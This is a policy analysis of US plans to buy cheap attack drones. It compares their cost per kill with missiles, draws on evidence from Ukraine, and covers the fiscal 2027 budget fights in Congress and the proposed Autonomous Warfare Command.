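The cost per kill is the full cost of one attempt divided by the probability that the attempt destroys the target. At $5,000 a drone, the planned price in the first phase of Drone Dominance, a kill costs $25,000 if 20% of attempts succeed and $100,000 if 5% do.

Crew and support costs are part of the cost of each attempt, so they also add up with every failure. If batteries, a reconnaissance drone overhead and the pilots' time add $2,000 to each attempt, the two figures rise to $35,000 and $140,000.

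For comparison, Pentagon budget documents from the early 2020s put the price at roughly $200,000 for a Javelin anti-tank missile, $100,000 for an Excalibur guided artillery shell and $2 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile. Prices have probably risen since. In RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, air-power specialist Justin Bronk puts a guided bomb at $20,000 to $30,000. The table assumes each of these weapons works 80% of the time. That is a generous round number, and nobody has measured the actual rate in a war like Ukraine's.

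| Weapon | Price | Assumed success | Cost per kill | Approximate reach | Explosive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone | $5,000 | 20% | $25,000 | 10 to 20 km | About 2 kg payload |
| Small attack drone | $5,000 | 5% | $100,000 | 10 to 20 km | About 2 kg payload |
| Guided bomb | $25,000 | 80% | $31,000 | Needs an aircraft near the target | 227 kg bomb |
| Guided shell | $100,000 | 80% | $125,000 | 40 km | 48 kg shell |
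| Anti-tank missile | $200,000 | 80% | $250,000 | 2.5 to 4 km | About 8 kg warhead |
| Cruise missile | $2 million | 80% | $2.5 million | 1,600 km | 450 kg warhead |

On these numbers, the drone costs less per kill than the anti-tank missile if it works more than 2% of the time, and less than the guided shell if it works more than 4% of the time. That very wide margin explains most of the enthusiasm for drones. The guided bomb costs only slightly more per kill than a drone that works 20% of the time, and it can flatten a building, but its price leaves out the jet and assumes that the jet can reach the target.

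Cheap unguided weapons are even more cost-effective. Jajcay puts a mortar shell at under $100, so the cost of one drone kill at a 20% success rate would buy at least 250 shells. Watling reports that gunners consider eight to ten artillery rounds enough to destroy a soft target (one that shell fragments can wreck). If a shell costs $3,000, those rounds would cost $24,000 to $30,000, about the same as a drone kill.

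Ukraine's experience makes a weaker case for cheap drones at American prices, which are ten times Ukrainian prices. Jajcay's team spent about $500 on materials per sortie, or roughly $1,200 per hit. An American unit with the same hit rate and a $5,000 drone would spend nearly $12,000 per hit.

A hit also often fails to destroy the target. Watling found that a tank with suitable extra protection can take 10 to 15 FPV hits and suffer only repairable damage. At Jajcay's hit rate, that many hits would take 23 to 35 sorties and cost between $116,000 and $174,000 at the American price. That is still below the table's figure for the Javelin, but the tank might be back in action within days. Time is a bigger problem than cost, because Jajcay's sorties took about 15 minutes from request to impact, so one crew would need nearly six hours to deliver ten hits.

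The drones' cost advantage nearly disappears at long range. About 10% of Ukraine's long-range strike drones reach their targets, according to a RUSI study reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* reports that Ukraine has to send 100 to 150 drones, at up to $80,000 each, to get ten through. At $80,000 each, that is $800,000 to $1.2 million for each drone that arrives.

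If LUCAS drones, at about $35,000 each, did equally badly, it would cost $350,000 to get one 18-kilogram payload to its target. That is over $19,000 a kilogram, compared with about $5,600 for a Tomahawk on the table's assumptions. LUCAS would match the Tomahawk's cost per kilogram if about 35% of the drones arrived. It may well achieve that against an enemy with weaker air defences than Russia's. Destroying a radar or a fuel tank also doesn't require the Tomahawk's 450-kilogram payload.

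Expensive weapons can also become much less effective. The same study found that Ukraine's hit rate with GMLRS, an American satellite-guided rocket, fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to about 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8% in 2025. A fall from 70% to 8% raises the cost per hit almost ninefold. Cost comparisons are therefore misleading if they assume that either missiles or drones always hit.

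### Jamming, weather and distance

Jamming caused more than half of the failures Jajcay recorded, and he describes FPV operations as effectively impossible where the enemy had jammers switched on. The most common countermeasure is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable instead of a radio link. In August 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, cited a Ukrainian official who said that Russian drones, mostly fibre-optic models, controlled every road into Pokrovsk and two other towns. A drone on a cable can also land beside a road and wait hours for a truck.

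The cable can snag, and the pilot cannot safely circle or double back. Jajcay, who had not flown these drones, wrote that 10 kilometres of cable roughly doubled the price and that several pilots resisted using the drones. Watling points out that the enemy can still find and attack the crew.

The other response is onboard guidance, which keeps the drone on its target after the radio link fails. Ukrainian pilots were unimpressed when Watling asked them about it in 2025. One commander said his pilots would never use it while they had a video feed, because it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness" against most targets. It worked best on targets with a regular outline, such as antennas, air-defence vehicles and other drones.

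A year later, the evidence for larger drones looked better. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, describes Ukrainian drones that have ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres, use AI guidance to home in on supply trucks, and cost only thousands of dollars each to make. Analysts identified 130 strikes by these drones on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, when Russia suffered its first net monthly loss of territory in years.

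RSIS credits the drones with shifting the war in Ukraine's favour, mainly because the two trends coincided. Hitting four trucks a day would not stop an army's supplies, although the true number of strikes was probably higher and fear of attack adds to the effect. The drones also dropped mines, and travel restrictions followed on part of one highway. RSIS goes too far in calling such drones immune to jamming. They have no control link to cut, but jamming can still throw off course any that rely on satellite navigation.

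Bad weather has no equally good solution. Jajcay says that wind, rain, snow or fog can ground an FPV drone. Ukraine's winter nights last 14 hours, and a model with night vision costs twice as much. Larger drones cope better with the weather. British intelligence blamed poor conditions for a fall in Russian long-range launches from about 5,400 in November 2025 to about 5,100 in December, a drop of only 6%. Artillery can keep firing in bad weather. Watling found that Ukrainian assault units now prefer to attack in such weather because enemy drones see less, while their own guns can still hit positions they have already measured.

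FPV drones also make most of their kills much closer than their advertised range. In Ukrainian military statistics that Watling reviewed, most FPV kills were within 3 kilometres of the forward Ukrainian positions, on either side. Russian attacks on pilots have pushed crews back, so drones use up more of their range reaching the front. The Russian drone unit Rubicon specialises in these attacks and has destroyed 70% of the drone teams in one Ukrainian brigade, according to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans. Crews are hard to replace. Ukraine's basic course lasts about five weeks, and Jajcay says a pilot can need months to become highly proficient.

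Defenders can also protect themselves cheaply. Bronk lists nets, bar armour, padding and short-range jammers, which Russian forces now use almost everywhere. FPV pilots have learned to fly through gaps in nets, and RSIS suggests that future drones could cut them, but getting past a net still takes time and uses up drones. Simulations can leave out the effect of these defences. In a 2025 NATO exercise that RSIS cites, Ukrainian drone operators "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and put two battalions out of action in a day. Exercises normally count a simulated hit as a kill, even though a real vehicle might have kept moving.

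Watling notes that a drone able to carry enough explosive for a hardened position is larger, more expensive and easier to shoot down. Ukrainian gunners prefer laser-guided shells for those targets because they hit harder and jammers cannot stop them.

A war over Taiwan would make the range problem much worse. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so Taiwanese troops could use FPV drones against Chinese soldiers landing on a beach but not against their departure ports. Ukraine's mid-range drones could in principle cross the strait if launched from Taiwan, but not from American bases in Japan or Guam.

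### Replacement or supplement

West has made cost his main argument. In May he told a House subcommittee that American forces were "winning every engagement and losing on the cost exchange" (West, *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, 2026). In July he told DefenseScoop that Hegseth had tasked DIU with cutting the cost per kill "dramatically", and that DIU would publish scorecards of its results, including its progress on cost (*DIU aims to reduce the military’s ‘cost per kill’*, 2026). West was a partner at Goldman Sachs before joining the government, and he describes buying cheap weapons as a way to "diversify our portfolio".

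That position is more modest than replacing costly weapons. West told Congress he wanted to replace "warfighters with economical fires and robots", so he was talking about replacing people in danger rather than any particular missile or aircraft. He also said FPV drones would be only a small part of the Pentagon's uncrewed forces.

The weakness of his measure is that if all kills count alike, a drone that hits one soldier would score higher than a missile that destroys an air-defence radar, even if the radar was protecting a whole front. Attack drones also do not solve the cost problem in defence, which makes up much of the cost exchange that worries him. Small Wars Journal's *The MQ-9 Gets Cheaper Teeth* (2026) describes one remedy, a guided rocket that costs $25,000 to $40,000 and is meant to shoot down $30,000 Iranian drones.

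Bronk argues that NATO should not copy Ukraine's dependence on drones. Ukraine turned to them partly because it was short of shells, missiles and soldiers, and many of its commanders still prize anti-tank missiles and guided shells for stopping an armoured attack quickly. In his view, drones kill so many Russians because mines, artillery and long-range missiles keep Russian troops dispersed and slow. If NATO gave up those weapons, Russia could concentrate on stopping drones, which it already does better than anyone. Senior officers in Ukraine's drone regiments also told Watling that they used FPV drones very inefficiently because they lacked alternatives.

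Bronk's 2025 argument that Ukraine was slowly losing ground despite its skill with drones is now out of date. By May 2026 Russian gains were close to zero and Ukraine had regained an overall drone advantage, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). But the same assessment describes Ukraine using that advantage to resume limited attacks with armoured vehicles.

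Russia's use of the Lancet, a one-way attack drone, offers a more direct test of whether cheap precision weapons replace artillery. If they do, Russian shelling should have fallen wherever Lancet use rose. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans compared weekly counts of shelling and Lancet strikes over about 130 weeks in three parts of the front. Shelling tended to be lower when Lancet use was higher, but the correlations were weak, at around −0.3. They also tested whether Lancet strikes came before a fall in shelling, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

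Their Lancet data came from a pro-Russian website, so the counts are probably uneven. Still, Russia kept buying other weapons. In 2024 it used more than 40,000 guided glide bombs, and at times that summer it fired 45,000 artillery rounds a day. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans conclude that drones complement Russian artillery. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* also describes drones mainly as "partners and extenders" of existing weapons and calls for more research by trained analysts.

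Ukraine's best assault units combine their weapons in the same way. In the sequence Watling describes, drones find and cut off a Russian position and pin down its defenders before jammers, artillery, tanks and infantry join the assault. Two Ukrainian commanders put losses at 5% to 10% in successful attacks of this kind, against up to 50% in failed attacks without these methods. Comparing successes with failures overstates the benefit. Drones cannot do the whole job because the jamming that protects the infantry also disrupts Ukraine's own FPV drones, and unguided artillery then has to take over.

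The Pentagon has been buying both cheap and costly weapons. *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* (Klare, 2025) describes Hegseth's cheap drones alongside uncrewed fighter jets that the Air Force expected to cost $25 million to $30 million each.

### Which tasks cheap drones can take over

The evidence for replacing costly weapons with drones is strongest for attacks on soldiers, light vehicles and exposed equipment within a few kilometres of a fairly static front. Bronk, the sceptic, agrees that drones have become the main cause of Russian losses there. Drones have also changed how armies behave. Ukrainian surveillance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the front in the first 24 days of August 2025, according to Watling, compared with 470 on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. Russia has since used more armour, but mainly in planned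 attacks.

Cutting supply roads is a second good use. FPV drones can cover the last few kilometres, and mid-range drones can reach much farther back. The evidence for mid-range drones spans less than a year, and Russia may yet find a way to counter them, as it did with GMLRS. But a supply truck is a soft target, worth far less than a cruise missile, and it usually has to follow a road.

Cheap long-range drones can also wear down air defences. Ukrainian units told Watling that one-way drones flying to a target without a pilot rarely succeeded and were easy to intercept. But when fired in large numbers, they made Russian air defences reveal their positions and use up interceptors, so cost per kill is the wrong measure for drones used this way. Ukraine has used this method to hit S-400 batteries, among Russia's best air defences, with American ballistic missiles.

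The case for using long-range drones on their own is more mixed. *Precise Mass in Action*, a study of Ukraine's campaign in the RUSI Journal, finds that current drones can have a strategic effect on the country they attack. They suit large, fragile targets such as refineries, which an attacker can hit repeatedly. Because only 10% arrive, they are a poor choice for attacking a bunker or anything that has to be destroyed on a particular day.

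Hardened positions, moving warships, massed armoured attacks and urgent calls for fire in bad weather still need artillery, missiles or aircraft. The Pentagon could save most by using drones where troops now fire expensive missiles because they have nothing cheaper. An infantry company could send several $5,000 drones at a truck instead of firing a $200,000 Javelin, and keep the Javelin for a tank that appears in fog.

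## The budget requests and Congress

An infantry company saves Javelins when it attacks trucks with drones, but this saves the Pentagon money only if it then buys fewer Javelins. The Pentagon did not propose such a trade in its fiscal year 2027 budget request, published in April 2026. It asked for a huge increase in drone spending and also for more fighters, ships and missiles. It requested most of the drone money through a reconciliation bill, which may never pass.

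### From $16.5 billion to about $75 billion

The fiscal 2026 request was the first with a separate section for autonomy, which came to $13.4 billion. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* lists $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater craft, $210 million for ground vehicles and $1.2 billion for software to run them together. The Pentagon requested another $3.1 billion for defences against drones. Some of the aircraft money was for large reusable machines such as the Navy's MQ-25 tanker, so little of the request resembled the plan Hegseth later described.

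For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for about four and a half times as much. Its briefing slides, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), list $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other uncrewed and counter-drone systems. DAWG's share was $54.6 billion, about 242 times the previous year's $225.9 million. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), that appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

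The Pentagon requested this money partly through ordinary appropriations, which budget documents call "discretionary", and partly through reconciliation, which they call "mandatory". Congress does not have to provide either. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) splits DAWG's total between the two.

| Requested for fiscal 2027 | Amount | Route |
|---|---|---|
| DAWG, ordinary budget | $1.0 billion | Appropriation |
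| DAWG, "drone dominance" | $53.6 billion | Reconciliation |
| Other uncrewed and counter-drone systems | $20.6 billion | Mostly appropriation |

The three rows total $75.2 billion. The slides give "over $74 billion", probably because they leave out DAWG's $1.0 billion or count it in the last row.

The $53.6 billion request for "drone dominance" is easily confused with the Drone Dominance Program, DIU's purchase of small attack drones, but it is nearly 50 times that program's budget. The program already has its first $1 billion, so the Gauntlet orders do not depend on the new request.

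### What the $53.6 billion would pay for

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the sum by purpose.

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems and signalling demand to industry | $16.85 billion | 31% |
| Defence against enemy drones | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Logistics under attack | $13.53 billion | 25% |
| Software to make systems work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
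| Personnel, exercises and upkeep | $4.32 billion | 8% |

Less than a third of the money would buy uncrewed systems, including boats, submersibles and ground vehicles as well as drones. The logistics money would pay for leased sites, thousands of container platforms and commercial transport to move them. An infantry squad with a case of FPV drones would need little of that, so the Pentagon was evidently planning for larger systems spread across long distances, as in the Pacific. The counter-drone money would protect more than 250 sites and buy no attack drones.

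$16.85 billion could buy drones in the numbers Hegseth mentioned. It would pay for 3.4 million small drones at $5,000 each, 5.6 million at $3,000 each, or about 480,000 LUCAS drones. The overview gives no quantities and refers readers to classified material for the details.

DAWG's request is also in the research budget rather than the procurement budget. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present it, defended the choice by saying that drones change within weeks. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), he said the Pentagon can buy things with research money, "but you just typically don't buy a large lot of one particular thing". Research money suits a series of small batches, but it is an odd way to buy millions of drones unless the services take over the large orders with their own procurement money.

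### Whether Hegseth's $50 billion is new money

IANS reported in October that the roughly $50 billion in additional funding was separate from the $53.6 billion in the fiscal 2027 request. If so, the Pentagon wanted more than $100 billion for autonomous systems. But the two sums are almost the same size and serve much the same purpose. Hegseth hoped to get the $50 billion through reconciliation, and the April overview places the whole $53.6 billion in a reconciliation bill too.

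Most likely, Hegseth was repeating the April request in round numbers, and "additional" meant on top of the ordinary budget. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reported later in October that AutoWarCom's start-up money was also to come from a reconciliation bill whose passage was in doubt, which is more consistent with one sum of money than with two.

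The sums may not overlap completely. The Pentagon wrote the April documents five months before Hegseth announced AutoWarCom, so they could not have listed the command's costs by name, although the $4.32 billion for personnel and exercises covers similar things. Officials could also have written a new request in the autumn. Without an itemised list for the $50 billion, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much the sums overlap, but adding them together would probably count most of the money twice.

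A third request makes double counting even easier. In June the White House asked Congress for extra money for the war with Iran, and press reports put the request at $67 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, Pentagon officials had warned that such a request might include weapons already in the fiscal 2027 budget.

### Where the money stands

By 8 December 2026, more than two months into the fiscal year, the Pentagon still had no full-year appropriation.

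| Measure | What it would do for DAWG | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation bill | Provide the requested $53.6 billion | Requested in April, passage in doubt |
| Defence appropriation | Provide $1.0 billion in the House committee's version | House committee bill in June, Senate draft in November, not enacted |
| NDAA | Authorise $1.0 billion in the earlier House and Senate committee versions | New text published, not enacted |
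| Stopgap | Continue roughly last year's rate | In force to 11 December, extension to 19 March 2027 proposed |

The extension is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) explains that it includes full-year money for Congress, military construction and veterans, but leaves out the main defence bill. At last year's rate, DAWG would have about $105 million for the 170 days from 1 October to 19 March. The current Congress ends on 3 January and its unfinished bills lapse then, so the next Congress would probably have to decide on the defence appropriation and any reconciliation bill.

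The NDAA is closer to becoming law. The House passed its version in July, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, appears to be the compromise between the two chambers. But the NDAA authorises spending without providing the money, and its earlier versions backed only DAWG's $1.0 billion.

Senate appropriators have tried to save part of the reconciliation request. Their 15 November draft would move nearly $69 billion of it into the regular defence budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*.

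The $69 billion cannot include all of the $53.6 billion for drones, because $9.4 billion of it is for the Golden Dome missile shield and a large part of the rest is for missiles. The draft does add money for drone and counter-drone technology, but its total is almost the same as the ordinary request, so cuts elsewhere apparently pay for the additions.

### What lawmakers object to

Many of the objections concern how the drones would be funded rather than the drones themselves. In April, Representative Ken Calvert, who chairs the House defence appropriations subcommittee, told Air Force officials to put their priorities "either in the base budget or in the supplemental". On 9 June two senior Republican appropriators, Senators Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, said they doubted that the Senate could pass a defence reconciliation bill. President Trump responded by demanding that Republicans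 pass it immediately, according to *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026). Novelly (2026) noted in *'A terrible risk'* that Trump's plans for ships, munitions and Golden Dome also relied on reconciliation.

Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said that reconciliation suited one-time increases and gave the Pentagon more flexibility over when to commit the money. That flexibility leaves Congress with less control. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2025 reconciliation law funded some broad purposes without the usual statement tying each provision to a budget line. With $53.6 billion to track and details classified, lawmakers could struggle to tell whether the Pentagon had bought what it promised.

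One-time money would also not provide the several years of steady demand that Senator Wicker had called for. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones, munitions and other priorities requires steady annual increases and cannot be achieved through "one-time infusions of cash alone."

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further on oversight. Section 837 of its NDAA would limit DAWG's funds and Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon submitted reports that earlier laws required.

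The trade publication DroneXL (2026) argued that DAWG, with a budget of $225.9 million, lacked the contracting staff, testing facilities and managers to spend $54.6 billion responsibly in twelve months. At that pace, DAWG would spend its entire previous annual budget in about a day and a half. The Pentagon has two reasonable answers. It calls the $53.6 billion a multi-year investment, and Hurst said the services would carry out many of the programmes. But even spread over five years, the money would come to almost $11 billion a year, about 48 times DAWG's last budget. The Pentagon has since folded DAWG into a new task force, so the office that would manage the spending differs somewhat from the one it described to Congress.

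### Conventional weapons in the same budget

DAWG's $54.6 billion is about 3.6% of the $1.5 trillion request, and the part for buying uncrewed systems is about 1.1%. Those shares alone don't disprove the claim that drones are replacing costly weapons, since cheap weapons should take up little of the budget. How the Pentagon treated the costly weapons is a better test.

| Programme | Fiscal 2027 request | Compared with fiscal 2026 | Response in Congress |
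|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 fighter | 85 aircraft | Up from 47 | Both NDAA versions authorise the 32 in the ordinary budget |
| F-15EX fighter | 24 aircraft | Up from 22 | Both versions authorise 24 |
| Patriot and THAAD interceptors | About 4,060 | 3,648 more | Both versions authorise the 294 in the ordinary budget |
| Navy ships | 34 ships for $65.8 billion | Ship procurement up 46% | Both versions add a destroyer |
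| E-7A radar aircraft | None | Pentagon sought to end funding | Senate committee's NDAA adds $1.5 billion |
| Black Hawk helicopter | 1 aircraft | Reduced | House NDAA raises it to 7 |
| Chinook helicopter | 5 aircraft | Reduced | House NDAA raises it to 12 |

The Pentagon expanded most of these programmes. One-way attack drones could not replace the three it reduced or ended, because the E-7A finds and tracks aircraft by radar and the helicopters carry troops and cargo. In *On the Department of War Budget Request for Fiscal Year 2027*, Hegseth (2026) also told senators that the Pentagon had decided to restart production of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large reusable drone.

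The budget also still includes the weapons that small drones could most plausibly replace. The Pentagon requested $490 million for 1,509 Javelins, or about $325,000 each. That $490 million would buy about 163,000 drones at $3,000 each. The Pentagon requested only $100 million for the Paladin, the Army's self-propelled howitzer, but House appropriators raised that to $670 million. Congress seems more willing to pay for cheaper missiles. The Senate Armed Services Committee would authorise $1.43 billion for a family of low-cost cruise missiles, including 3,000 rounds.

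Much of the expansion in conventional weapons depends on the same bill as the drones, and that bill's passage is doubtful. The reconciliation request included 53 of the 85 F-35s. If Congress funded only the other 32, the Pentagon would buy fewer F-35s than it did the year before.

In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if reconciliation failed, officials would have to ask how many "exquisite" weapons they were "willing to sacrifice" for low-cost autonomous ones, Freedberg reported. The Pentagon had requested money for both kinds of weapon, so replacing one with the other was a fallback in case of a budget shortfall. Congress would also have to agree to the cuts, and in 2026 its committees restored money for helicopters and radar aircraft that the Pentagon was willing to give up.

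### The price of a million small drones

A million small drones would cost $5 billion at $5,000 each, or about $3 billion at the Pentagon's latest target price of about $3,000. The lower total is slightly less than the $3.28 billion the Navy requested for its destroyer programme, including one new ship. Both drone totals exclude the other costs of being able to use the drones.

The warhead suppliers have not published prices, but every $1,000 spent per warhead would add $1 billion to the cost of a million drones. Communications equipment, such as controllers, relays and, for some models, fibre-optic cable, also costs extra. If troops used up 200,000 drones a year in training, replacing them would cost $600 million to $1 billion annually, not counting instructors' pay. Storage requires secure buildings for the explosives and careful handling of lithium batteries, which deteriorate with age.

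The April request gives a rough idea of the support costs. For each dollar requested for uncrewed systems, the Pentagon wanted about $1.33 for logistics, software, personnel and upkeep, excluding defence against enemy drones.

| | At $3,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Buying one million drones | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| Adding support at the April ratio | $7 billion | $11.6 billion |
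| Replacing half the stock each year | $1.5 billion a year | $2.5 billion a year |

The ratio probably overstates support for small drones, because the Pentagon devised it for a mix that included boats and long-range aircraft. It may also leave out warheads.

Even $11.6 billion is less than a quarter of the reconciliation request. Congress could therefore pay for a first million small drones through ordinary appropriations over two or three years, without passing the $350 billion bill. The Pentagon needs closer to $50 billion for the rest of its plan, especially the larger drones, boats, Pacific logistics and defences against other countries' drones.

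## The Autonomous Warfare Command and how the forces would change

Even with full funding from Congress, the Pentagon would need units trained to use the drones. Replicator never solved that problem. In June 2026 a Senate staffer said the "real issue" with Replicator was that officials bought systems without a coherent way to "force generate" them, which means turning people and equipment into trained units. Hegseth has proposed AutoWarCom to solve this problem.

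### From a regional experiment to a four-star command

In April 2026, Southern Command, the US headquarters for Central and South America and the Caribbean, announced an autonomous warfare command of its own. The new command would use uncrewed systems against drug cartels and in disaster relief, according to the trade site MeriTalk. About a week later, on 29 April, Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would "shortly announce" a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare. MeriTalk reported that it was unclear whether he meant Southern Command's new headquarters or another one.

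A sub-unified command is part of a larger combatant command, and its commander reports to the head of that larger command. Joint Special Operations Command, which runs many of the most secret American raids, is a sub-unified command of Special Operations Command. The defense secretary can approve a sub-unified command himself, but it has to compete for money and attention with the larger command's other work.

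On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for an NDAA with a bigger proposal, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command under a four-star officer. Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) overstates the provision in its headline. The committee described it as "permitting the establishment" of the command, so the Pentagon could have chosen not to create it.

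Committee staff told reporters that members arrived at the idea after a long debate, in which they also considered creating a new military service or leaving the work to the existing ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that Ukraine and Russia influenced them by creating separate drone forces in 2024 and 2025. The committee intended the central command to build up drone units quickly and then pass that work to the services "sometime in the future", according to a staffer quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026).

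Hegseth adopted the four-star version in a speech on 30 September at Quantico, a Marine Corps base in Virginia. AutoWarCom would be the twelfth combatant command and the first new one since Space Command in 2019. It was the first of six initiatives in the speech, which also covered officer training, base security and a new office for religious affairs. Hegseth called it "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history".

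### The design and the interim team

AutoWarCom would be responsible for a type of warfare rather than a region. Hegseth wants it to have its own people, budget and purchasing authority. Each service would also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). A component normally supplies its service's units to the joint commander and handles those units' pay, supplies and discipline.

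The Army moved first. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, or FASCOM, which looks like the obvious candidate for the Army's component. *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) reports that Telle also ordered a senior buyer for autonomous systems and a redesign of at least six kinds of formation, including armour, aviation and supply. The order extended two drone jobs, 15X and 390A, to "all applicable Army units". 15X is the Army's new speciality for soldiers who operate tactical drones, and 390A is for warrant officers, the Army's technical experts.

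New job codes matter because they make drone flying a speciality, with its own school, promotions and instructors. A soldier who learns to fly drones as a sideline may go back to being a rifleman at the next posting, and the Army loses the skill.

Until the command exists, Project Agincourt does the planning. Hegseth named the project after the 1415 battle in which a smaller English army with longbows beat French knights in armour, though Vincent noted that France went on to win the war.

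Owen West is the project's chief executive and handles money, risk and scale. Max Strasiser, the chief operating officer, is responsible for how troops would use the equipment in combat. Strasiser is a senior chief petty officer in the Navy SEALs and was the first enlisted SEAL to graduate from the Navy's test pilot school. He previously led the development of uncrewed boats and aircraft at the SEALs' most secretive unit. The two men also run the portfolio office that sets common standards for drones, so they direct the suppliers of the organization they are designing.

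On 30 November, West and Strasiser sent a one-page memo to the Pentagon's senior leaders, including the four-star combatant commanders. They wrote that the Pentagon had approved AutoWarCom's mission, which is to work with industry to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces while "winning the cost exchange". The memo set deadlines of 4 December for guidance to the services on robotics careers, 31 December for talks with Congress about the command's powers, and 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander.

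That mission is mostly about supply and preparation. It mentions combat power but does not specify who would command a drone battalion in a war over Taiwan. Under the usual arrangement, Indo-Pacific Command would command the battalion after AutoWarCom had trained and equipped it.

### What needs a law

The powers Hegseth wants require authorisation from Congress, but creating the headquarters probably does not. Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs that authorisation, but Section 161 of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, lets the president establish combatant commands and notify Congress afterwards. President Trump ordered the creation of Space Command by memorandum in December 2018.

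| What AutoWarCom needs | Who can provide it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A headquarters | The president | Planned for 1 October 2027 |
| A four-star commander | The president nominates, the Senate confirms | Pentagon's choice due by 7 January |
| Its own powers to buy, train and organise | Congress | No law passed, talks due by 31 December |
| Start-up money | Congress | Depends largely on a doubtful reconciliation bill |
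| Service components and career fields | The defense secretary and the services | Army had ordered its new command |

The Senate voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to begin debating the Senate committee's bill, short of the 60 votes required, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. By 8 December Congress had not enacted an NDAA. The June provision was narrower than Hegseth's plan. It included "limited acquisition authorities", mainly for buying drones already on the market, and special powers over testing. The armed services, by contrast, can develop a weapon from scratch and recruit people to operate it.

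Congress usually finishes the NDAA in December, so talks that last until 31 December will probably end too late to shape the fiscal 2027 act. The next act would normally become law in December 2027, two months after AutoWarCom is due to start work.

West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That could give the command considerable authority. Hegseth could let its commander direct purchases that DIU or the portfolio office makes with money they already have. But he cannot appropriate money, and the next defense secretary could revoke any authority he had delegated.

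The November memo set 1 October 2027 as the date for *initial operational capability*, meaning that a command can begin part of its work. The Pentagon has a lot of freedom to decide what counts, so the headquarters is likely to exist on time in some form.

### How warfighting acquisition is meant to work

Hegseth calls the new buying method "warfighting acquisition, not just acquisition that happens at the Pentagon". Troops would work directly with engineers and companies to test changes and revise them based on the results. Commanders near the front would have more say over what to buy and some of the money to buy it. In an open letter in October, West and Strasiser proposed measuring success by how fast a problem in the field gets a working solution that companies can produce in quantity (*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

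An infantry company, for example, might lose the control link to its drones 2 kilometres out because the enemy has a new jammer. A $200 radio on a different frequency would fix the problem.

In the normal process, the company reports the problem through its battalion and brigade. A requirements office then decides whether other units have the same problem and, if so, rewrites the official description of what the drone must do. The programme manager looks for money and, if the current budget has none to spare, may have to wait for the next one, which the Pentagon starts writing more than a year before the fiscal year begins. Contracting staff then change the order or hold a competition. The factory changes its production line only after testers have checked the radio's range, its security and whether it could set off the warhead. The Pentagon has a faster route for urgent needs in combat,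 but even that allows up to two years.

Under warfighting acquisition, an engineer from the drone's maker would already be working with the company's troops. They could fit the new radio that week and fly 50 sorties against a copy of the jammer. If it worked, the battalion could buy 500 radios for $100,000 with money AutoWarCom had passed down. The command would send the results to other drone makers and pay to put the radio in every new drone, and DIU would add the jammer to the next Gauntlet. The first units might have the fix within weeks.

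Some of the slow steps exist for good reasons, though. Somebody has to check that a new radio can't detonate a warhead in a soldier's hands. The radio must comply with the rules on Chinese parts, and its frequency must not interfere with other American forces or, in peacetime, with civil aviation. Congress also appropriates money for particular purposes, so a battalion can't simply spend its training budget on developing weapons.

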